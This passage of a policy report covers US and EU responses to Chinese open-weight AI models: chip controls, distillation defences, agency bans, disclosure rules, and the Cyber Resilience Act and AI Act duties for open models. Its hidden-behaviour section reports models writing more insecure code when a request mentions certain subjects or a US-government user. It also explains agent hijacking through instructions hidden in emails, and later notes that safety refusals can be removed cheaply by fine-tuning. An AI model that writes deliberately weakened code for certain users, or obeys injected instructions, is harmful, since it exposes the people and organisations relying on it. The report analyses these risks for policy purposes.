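| Testing under the US framework | Chinese open-weight models exempt, according to August reports |
| Limits on renting American chips abroad | In force since 16 November |
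| Removal of DeepSeek from civilian agencies | In force since 24 July |
| Wider bans on government use | Two proposals before Congress in October |
| Public disclosure by companies | Under discussion in November |
| National programme for American open models | Two House committees recommended it on 20 November |

Software companies evidently still thought restrictions were possible. On 2 December their trade group, the Business Software Alliance, was urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

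### Hidden behaviour, content rules and dependence

Some Chinese models behave differently depending on who is using them or what the user mentions. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, collects the evidence. In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the request mentioned a subject such as Tibet, even if the subject had nothing to do with the task. In June 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen reported that three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government.

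Neither result proves sabotage. Training a model to avoid certain subjects might accidentally make it behave badly around them in other ways. The institute acknowledges that there is no public evidence of a state-planted backdoor. But a company that installs the faulty code is vulnerable whatever the cause, and would need to review the model's code carefully.

In 2025, US government testers at CAISI found other weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. Agents built on these models were on average 12 times more likely to be hijacked than agents built on two American models. In a hijacking, an attacker hides an instruction in material the agent reads, such as an email, and the agent obeys it. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model, so openness was not the cause.

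Chinese law also affects the models' answers about politics. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did, even in English and when run from downloaded weights. This would be a serious problem in a model used to teach history, but would hardly matter in one used to sort delivery complaints.

The argument against depending on Chinese AI models draws on the experience with the Chinese company Huawei. Congress warned about Huawei's network equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. In a joint report of 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China argue that AI models will be even harder to remove than Huawei's equipment because companies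 can rename them and build them into other products. The committees add that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

The comparison fits only partly, because a telephone network needs spare parts and updates from its supplier, while a company that has downloaded a model's weights depends on the developer only for the next model.

The House report warns that Chinese models may have faults that ordinary tests miss. In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, the security columnist Tom Uren (2026) calls this "a bit handwavy" because it could be true of any AI system. He is right that any system could have undetected faults, but CrowdStrike and Booz Allen measured differences in particular models. Uren thinks the larger danger is that American companies fail to compete.

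### Chips

Controls on chips can affect a model before anyone has trained it. They apply to American chipmakers and their customers, and could slow the development of a secret Chinese military model as well as an open one.

The United States already bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies can rent them in other countries. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Commerce's November rule requires overseas data centres to identify their end users if they serve companies from China, Russia or certain other countries. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) instead describes restrictions on data centres located in those countries, but the passage it quotes from the rule refers to companies headquartered there, which supports ABC News' broader reading.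 The rule also requires new licences to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that chips will be diverted.

The rule does not stop China from using chips it makes itself, smuggled chips or chips it can still buy lawfully. The House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* found that China buys large volumes of advanced chips legally and is still the largest market for chipmaking equipment. Enforcement has also been slow. In 2024, Commerce began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and a criminal investigation was still under way in November 2026.

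Chip controls cannot affect the weights of Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, which are already public. The controls can only delay their successors and perhaps raise the price of renting computers to run them in China.

### Distillation

American AI companies can make distillation harder without a new law. In October Anthropic restricted users' ability to edit conversation histories, introduced a system to detect large-scale copying, and limited or banned suspicious accounts. Anthropic claims that these measures cut by 90% to 99% the reasoning text that copiers could extract (Zhou 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*).

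If that is right, and new accounts are no easier to detect than old ones, a copier would need ten to a hundred times as many accounts to collect the same amount of text. That would be expensive, though perhaps still affordable for a large company. The measures apply only to Anthropic's customers. A copier can move to a provider with weaker defences, so Anthropic wants other companies to adopt similar measures.

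The US government has mostly issued accusations and warnings. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and said officials had found watermarks from American models in Chinese ones, Tom's Hardware reported. In September, three US security agencies linked six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, to "industrial-scale" distillation, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). Sanctions might deter further distillation, but they would not remove what published models have already learned.

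### Blacklists and hosting companies

The Commerce Department's Entity List, a trade blacklist that officials discussed using against Chinese AI developers, restricts exports to listed companies but does not by itself stop Americans from using what those companies publish. Hugging Face could still use Z.ai's GLM-5.2 after the July break-in, even though Z.ai is already on the list.

A government committee approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the same list in 2025. The administration held off to avoid worsening relations with Beijing, according to a Reuters report summarised in OODA Loop's *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek*. A listing would make it harder for DeepSeek to buy American technology but would leave its existing models in use.

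Treasury sanctions like those that affected the Russian maintainers would go further. They could stop American companies from paying Moonshot for its online service or negotiating a licence with it. American engineers might also have to stop working with Moonshot's staff on shared code. It is less clear whether running an already downloaded Moonshot model would count as doing business with the company.

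Making hosts liable would affect more of the models' everyday users. Many startups cannot afford the hardware for a very large model, so they rent access from a cloud company that runs the weights. Amazon or Microsoft might drop Chinese models rather than accept the legal risk. The rule would not affect foreign hosts, companies with their own hardware or criminals who rent servers.

Frightening the largest cloud companies away from hosting Chinese models could also make some uses less safe. Dean Ball, an OpenAI strategist, wrote that it would "just drive startups to sketchier providers". He expected the government to create enough uncertainty to make regulated businesses avoid Chinese models, but not enough to frighten off the big hosts.

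### Government agencies and contractors

The firmest action so far concerns the government's own computers. MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* reports that the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies on 24 July to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them, but did not make the order public until October. The order also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's technology, but exempts national security systems and purchases by the Defense Department and intelligence agencies.

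Contractors whose civilian contracts include the relevant clause must check for DeepSeek in what they supply or use on the job, including subcontractors' products. If they find any, they must report it within three business days, according to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). Agencies had until 22 September, 60 days after the order, to request an exception. Contractors who learned of the order from the October notice were therefore too late to ask an agency to request one.

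The department's main reasons apply better to DeepSeek's app than to its open weights. The app sends users' questions to servers in China, but an agency running the downloaded model on its own machine would not send them anywhere. The department's other concern, that the models may produce biased or harmful answers, does apply to the weights.

The order also does not cover any other Chinese developer. Reuters found in September that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. Two proposals in Congress would close this gap. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would bar the federal government from buying or using models from "foreign entities of concern", including software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would apply to the Defense Department and name ten Chinese developers. It would also cover derivatives,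 such as models fine-tuned or distilled from a restricted one.

Without the rule on derivatives, anyone could evade the ban by fine-tuning a model and renaming it. But inspectors would have to rely largely on developers to report truthfully where their models came from. The rule would also affect American products. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and some of the largest American open releases of 2026 are built on Chinese models, according to the Manhattan Institute.

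The House committees want to extend the restrictions to all Chinese-developed models used in federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions of critical infrastructure such as power grids. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the committees would also stop recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from spending the money on such models. These limits would apply to organisations that the government pays or regulates, but not to an ordinary software company with no public-sector customers.

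### Companies that use Chinese models

The administration has considered a milder rule that would require those companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The rule would apply to Airbnb, whose customer-service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen.

Such a notice would give customers information they may want, but little about their actual risk. A company that runs Qwen on its own computers and checks the model's answers would publish the same notice as one that sends private messages to a server in China. DoorDash, for example, told the House committees that it treats a model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and checks that model files are authentic. A better notice would state where the model runs and what it can do without human approval. Companies that do not know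 what their suppliers use could not disclose it accurately.

Political pressure alone has had some effect. Cursor told the committees it planned to explore phasing out Chinese open models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Cursor belongs to SpaceX, which develops its own Grok models, so it also has a commercial reason to switch.

### What restrictions would cost

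A general ban on Chinese models would remove a cheap competitor to American ones. According to the House committees' figures, American models can cost up to 30 times as much per unit of text. At that ratio, a startup paying $2,000 a month for a Chinese model would pay $60,000 for an American one. The comparison leaves out companies that run Chinese models on their own machines, whose costs depend on hardware and staff.

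Usage is also hard to measure. In August, 60% of American requests on OpenRouter, by volume of text, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter connects developers to many models, but its figures probably exaggerate the Chinese share of all AI use because large companies often buy closed models directly. The figures also leave out every copy on a private machine, which is why House Homeland Security Committee investigators consider much of the use hard to track.

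Those private copies are the main limit on what any ban could achieve. The House report describes attacks on South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026. Public reports say the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If they are right, this harm is better documented than many in this debate. But an American rule on hosting or government purchases would not have stopped that attacker, and it would have kept some defenders from using the same models unless it exempted security research, as the China FIREWALL Act would.

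Restrictions could also isolate the United States. After the June order against Anthropic, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that if Washington could "turn off the switch" overnight, American AI companies would suffer along with their customers. Foreign businesses that share this worry may prefer a Chinese model they can keep using. If American companies are barred from using it, they have less reason to find and fix its faults, and foreign developers would build on Chinese models without them. Removing the Russian maintainers had a similar effect on a much smaller scale, since American colleagues lost the benefit of their work while Russian companies could still use the kernel.

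### Supplying an American alternative

Making good American open models cheaper would reduce dependence on Chinese ones without any bans. The House committees propose a national initiative that would offer developers public computing power, shared testing facilities and lawful access to leading American models for training. The only obligations would be any conditions attached to this help. Buyers could still choose a Chinese model, so the initiative would succeed only if the American ones were good and cheap enough.

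Some American open models are already available, including Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Beam, which the startup Reflection AI released in October. But Chinese developers have generally offered more permissive terms. The Manhattan Institute reports that 81% of Chinese releases with more than 20 billion weights carry Apache 2.0 or MIT licences, compared with 29% of American ones. American developers could adopt more permissive licences without a subsidy.

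The institute instead proposes a trade. Leading AI companies want protection from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against distillation and other security threats. To get it, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule that startups could plan around. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

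The exchange would bind only companies that accepted it, and a company could refuse if it expected to lose more from publishing its models than it gained from cooperating. The loss could be large, because hosts would compete to offer the published model at little more than the cost of computing.

The institute admits that a suitable model would have to be strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the companies' intellectual property. AISI estimates the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months, which suggests that the range of suitable models is narrow. If American companies published each model a year after launch, it would probably be worse at hacking than the best Chinese open model. If they published after three months, the Chinese models might not yet have caught up, and attackers would gain new abilities once the weights were public. The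 evaluators could reduce the danger by approving only models that added little to what people could already download, but such models would give users less reason to switch.

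## European law on open software and open models

While American officials have mostly argued about who may supply or use an open model, the European Union has legislated on who is responsible for a product that anyone may copy and change. Its Cyber Resilience Act (2024) covers software and connected devices, and places most duties on companies that earn money from them. The AI Act, also from 2024, places duties on developers of large AI models even if they give the models away.

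### The first draft and the commercial line

The Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of digital products, from baby monitors to phone apps, to design them securely and fix their flaws. After the Commission proposed it in September 2022, several open-source organisations warned of a "chilling effect on open source software development", according to the encyclopedia article *Cyber Resilience Act*. Open-source foundations rarely sell software, but many take money from companies or charge for services. The draft had no separate category for them, so a foundation could have faced a manufacturer's duties and fines over code that volunteers wrote and anyone could download.

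The final act applies only to products supplied "in the course of a commercial activity". Someone who publishes open-source software can cross that line by:

- charging for the software
- charging more than cost for technical support
- using free software to make money from another service
- requiring users' personal data for purposes other than security, compatibility or interoperability
- taking donations that exceed costs, with the aim of making a profit.

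Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, company donations, patches from company engineers and regular releases do not by themselves make an open-source project commercial. The act does not cover nonprofits that spend any surplus they make on nonprofit aims, or programmers who contribute to someone else's project. Under the European Commission's guidance, open-source software that isn't monetised is also generally outside the act, but Thomas Murray's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

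Whether the act applies depends on money, not on how many people rely on the code. For example, it would have required nothing of Lasse Collin, despite the wide use of xz. This is fair to volunteers, but it means that essential code may have no one upstream with a legal duty to keep it safe.

### Open-source software stewards

Lawmakers created the role of open-source software steward for foundations. A steward is an organisation, other than the manufacturer, that gives sustained support to particular open-source products intended for commercial use and keeps them viable. The Linux Foundation looks like a clear case. A lone maintainer like Collin cannot be a steward, because the definition covers only legal persons, such as companies and foundations.

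Stewards have three main duties. They must write a security policy that promotes secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities. They must cooperate with the authorities when asked. They must also report serious incidents on the systems they provide to the software's developers and, if they help develop the software, vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting.

Authorities cannot fine a steward for breaking any of these rules, so compliance depends largely on foundations' goodwill and on pressure from the companies that use their code. This is probably a sensible compromise, because a foundation that feared large fines could stop supporting a project, which would not make the project any safer.

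It is less clear which organisations at the margins count as stewards. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission publishes final Cyber Resilience Act implementation guidance* criticises the Commission for not exempting organisations that give only incidental support. A company that lends a project a server might worry about becoming a steward, but the definition requires much more than that, and stewards do not face fines, which limits the company's risk.

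### From a volunteer's library to a baby monitor

Suppose Ana writes a small video library in her spare time and publishes it under an open-source licence. A foundation later takes on the project, hosts the code and helps to manage releases. A company then builds the library into a baby monitor and sells it in Europe. Once the act applies in full, their duties will be:

| | Legal position | Main duties | Maximum fine |
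|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Outside the act | None | None |
| Foundation | Steward | Security policy, cooperation, some reports | None |
| Company | Manufacturer | Secure design, checks on the library, security updates, reports | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The company is responsible for the whole monitor, including Ana's code. It must normally provide security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. If it finds a flaw in the library, it must tell whoever maintains the library and share any fix it writes. Ana does not have to accept the fix or even reply. If she abandons the library, the company has to repair its own copy or replace it.

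If Ana sold a paid edition, she would become the manufacturer of that product. Another company could also take on a manufacturer's duties, at least for the part it changed, by substantially modifying the monitor and selling it. A change counts as substantial if, for example, it increases the security risk in a way the original manufacturer had not foreseen, but an ordinary security fix doesn't count.

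The duty to share fixes should help maintainers, who already receive far more reports than repairs. But if 200 manufacturers use Ana's library and 50 of them find the same flaw, she could receive 50 reports of it. The act also lets the Commission set up voluntary security checks of open-source software. Manufacturers could pay for these checks, which might bring money to a project that has none, but the act does not require anyone to pay.

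### Checking code that nobody sells

Manufacturers must take reasonable care when they use open-source components. The act suggests checking that a component gets regular security updates and has no vulnerabilities listed in public databases, or running extra tests. xz 5.6.0 would have passed the first two checks, since Jia Tan published updates and nobody had reported the backdoor. Only extra tests might have exposed it, and under the act the amount of testing depends on the risk.

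The act bars manufacturers from putting a product on the market with a known exploitable vulnerability. This rule is difficult to apply to the Linux kernel because new CVEs appear daily and are hard to sort by danger. The act may therefore push manufacturers to install the latest stable kernel regularly instead of assessing each flaw.

### Reporting since September 2026

The act's reporting duty for manufacturers began on 11 September 2026. If the baby-monitor company learns at 9 a.m. on Monday that someone is exploiting a flaw in its product, it must send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and a fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. It must send a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The reports go through a single online platform to a national security response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

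According to Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report*, the reporting period starts when the company is reasonably certain, after a prompt first assessment, that an attack has happened. Companies do not have to report a flaw that a researcher has found but nobody has exploited. Most of the many bugs that people now find with AI should therefore not trigger a report.

The remaining rules apply from 11 December 2027, as do stewards' limited reporting duties, according to Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements*. Manufacturers already have to report attacks on older products, but products placed on the market before that December 2027 date are exempt from the other requirements unless someone substantially modifies them. The maker of a phone already sold may therefore still take months to deliver a kernel fix without breaking this law.

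### What the AI Act excuses open models from

The AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, whom it calls providers. The European Commission considers a model general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ computing operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. That much computing costs about $200,000, assuming a processor that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour. Many university projects fall below the threshold, but a well-funded research institute can exceed it.

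Providers of free and open-source models are excused from some of the paperwork:

| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
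| EU representative, if the provider is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Risk assessment, adversarial testing, incident reports and security | No | No | Yes |

The first two exemptions make some sense because people can examine a published model. But a company cannot tell from the weights whose books or photographs the developer used, so the copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory. Under the exemption, companies that build on an open model also lose the right to documentation that a closed provider would have to give them, and must rely on what the developer publishes.

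Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, even this relief applies only if the licence lets people use, modify and redistribute the model without commercial restrictions. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* adds that the developer must publish the model's weights, instructions for use and information about its architecture, and must not monetise it.

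PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* gives two examples of monetisation. One is dual licensing, where a developer offers the model free to some users but charges businesses. The other is collecting personal data in return for access, which doesn't count as monetisation if the developer uses the data only for security and gains nothing commercially.

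By these rules, Meta's Llama licences would probably fail because the largest services need special permission. Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 would probably fail too, because some large companies must pass a review before using the model commercially. The Commission's test is stricter about money than the Open Source AI Definition, which allows developers to charge, but the test requires less information about the training data.

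### The threshold of 10²⁵ operations

The relief ends when a model poses what the AI Act calls systemic risk, roughly the potential to cause large-scale harm. The act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per weight for each token. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 50 trillion tokens would therefore need about 3 × 10²⁵ operations (6 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10¹³), three times the threshold.

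Lawmakers had good reason not to exempt the most powerful models from testing just because their weights were public. Publishing such a model may replace some paperwork, but it does not make the model less able to help an attacker, and may make it more able. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* lists release strategy and the possibility of removing safeguards among the factors that can affect systemic risk.

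Computing power is only a rough measure of danger, however. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that the act requires evidence of actual systemic risk as well as high capability, since near-perfect safeguards might make even one of the most advanced models harmless. That argument would help developers of closed models more than developers of open ones, because users of open weights can remove the safeguards.

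### A company that fine-tunes an open model

Suppose a software company in Lyon downloads the 100-billion-weight model from the example above, fine-tunes it on 2 billion tokens of customer emails, and uses it as a support chatbot. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute.

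| | Operations | Approximate cost at the prices above |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 3 × 10²⁵ | $62 million |
| One-third threshold | 10²⁵ | $21 million |
| The company's fine-tuning | 1.2 × 10²¹ | $2,500 |

The company's compute is less than 1/8,000 of the limit, so the original developer remains the model's provider. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* on artificialintelligenceact.eu instead gives a fixed limit of one-third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk, but the company would be far below that too.

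It must still make sure its chatbot tells customers that they are talking to a machine. If it used the same model to score loan applicants, it would also have to meet the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems once those rules take effect.

A company that exceeded the one-third threshold when modifying an ordinary model would have to document only its changes and the data it added. If it modified a systemic-risk model, it would take on all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission.

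This threshold spares thousands of small companies from responsibility for models they did not build. But it measures how much computing a modification used, not what the modification did. Anthropic found that removing GLM-5.3's built-in refusals took little computing, so someone could publish a version without them and stay far below the limit. The Cyber Resilience Act's test for modified products is better in this respect, because it depends on whether the change increased the risk. Applying such a test to models would be harder, since even fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can accidentally weaken safeguards, and a small company might not notice. Regulators could reserve the duty for people who deliberately remove safeguards and distribute the result.

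The two laws also differ in what the company downstream can do. A manufacturer can inspect and repair Ana's library, whereas the Lyon company can test a model but can't reliably find a backdoor or correct a dangerous ability at its source. That is a reason to leave more responsibility with the model's developer, especially when the person downstream is a criminal, who will not carry out any legal duty.

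### Enforcement powers since August 2026

Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, with more time for models already on the market, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and have a model taken off the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

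On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In one, the office asked developers about safety, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients. The requests are not findings that anyone broke the law.

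The AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the July attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI says the first three to six months will probably set the tone for years. She wants regulators to concentrate on the few developers of the most capable models, and the shortage of evaluators may force them to do so.

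The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments from 2026, delays other parts of the act. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The Lyon company would have until December 2027 to prepare its loan-scoring system, but the developer of the underlying model already has to comply. The package also adds the ban on systems that make sexual abuse imagery.

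### Monitoring and correcting public weights

The Commission's voluntary Code of Practice, which shows providers how to meet their duties, acknowledges that published weights are hard to monitor. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that the Code encourages developers of open models to focus on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users.

Developers can still do some monitoring. Many run their own paid service alongside the published weights, as Z.ai does, and can learn from misuse there. They can study popular modified versions, accept reports from users and researchers, and ask hosting sites to remove a dangerous version. They can also publish a corrected model and explain why people should switch.

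The AI Office therefore has to decide how much monitoring to expect. If it demanded as much as a closed provider can do, nobody could lawfully publish the weights of a systemic-risk model in Europe. If it accepted tests before release, those tests would have to cover what the model could do after an attacker modified it, as OpenAI tried to do by maliciously fine-tuning gpt-oss. Relying on such tests is more reasonable, provided regulators are willing to object when a model fails them.

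Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. For open weights, that is the only stage at which an order could keep the whole model out of circulation, so a team of 36 would need to know about the model early and test it quickly to object in time.

### Developers outside the EU

Both laws cover foreign suppliers. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, an importer must check that a foreign product complies before placing it on the European market, so authorities can act against a business in Europe if the manufacturer ignores the law. A model download has no comparable importer, since a user in Lyon can get the weights directly from a site in another country.

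The AI Act normally requires foreign providers to appoint a representative in the EU, but it exempts providers of open-source models without systemic risk. The exemption saves small research groups money but leaves regulators with no one in Europe to contact. Providers of systemic-risk models must appoint a representative even if the model is open-source, though a developer willing to ignore the Act's testing rules could also ignore this requirement.

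The Commission has most influence over companies that earn money in Europe or hope to. It could fine them or keep their paid services off the market. A Chinese developer with no European business would have less to lose, so it could be more practical for the Commission to act against European cloud companies that host the developer's models. That would resemble the American idea of making hosts liable for Chinese models, and would have the same weakness. A developer can also try to keep out of Europe, as Meta did when its newer Llama licences excluded people in the EU.

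### Too much relief or too little

Some critics think the AI Act makes it too easy for companies to call a model open. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) warns of "open-washing", in which a company claims the benefits of openness while withholding documentation or parts of the technology, or restricting access. It notes that the act does not define a free and open-source licence. The Commission's guidelines, published a month later, address many of these concerns by ruling out commercial restrictions and paid dual licences. But the guidelines are not legally binding, so a company could still challenge their interpretation in court.

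Honest mistakes may be more common than deliberate evasion. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), a study of compliance reporting on Hugging Face, suggests that many publishers may wrongly believe that uploading a model there earns them the exemption. It cites earlier research in which fewer than half of the models had a model card, the page where developers normally describe how a model works. Publishers who mention the act often claim to comply or pass responsibility to users in a couple of sentences, without explaining how they comply. This makes it hard for users and the AI Office to tell who qualifies for the exemption.

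Other dangerous models may fall outside the rules altogether. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that a model such as ESM3, which designs proteins, could make biological weapons easier to develop, but that the act's ambiguous wording and the Commission's narrow guidelines seem to keep it out of the systemic-risk category. The guidelines cover models that produce language, images or video, but not proteins. This gap is more serious than open-washing because it removes the duty to assess the danger, whereas open-washing mostly reduces a company's paperwork.

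*EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) argues that scientists who publish their models, as major AI conferences expect, could become subject to the act. An open licence would not protect them if they released a high-risk system or a model with systemic risk, and would exempt them from only some of the obligations for other general-purpose models. The paper adds that many computer scientists find it hard to license their code correctly.

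Few academic groups can afford to train a systemic-risk model, so most will probably face lighter duties. A group that trains a general-purpose model needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. The summary should be easy for a project like OLMo, which already publishes that data. High-risk systems are a bigger worry, because a small university team could build one without much computing power, for example to grade students' work. Under the Omnibus, such a team has until December 2027 to establish whether publishing the system makes the team responsible for how a school uses it.
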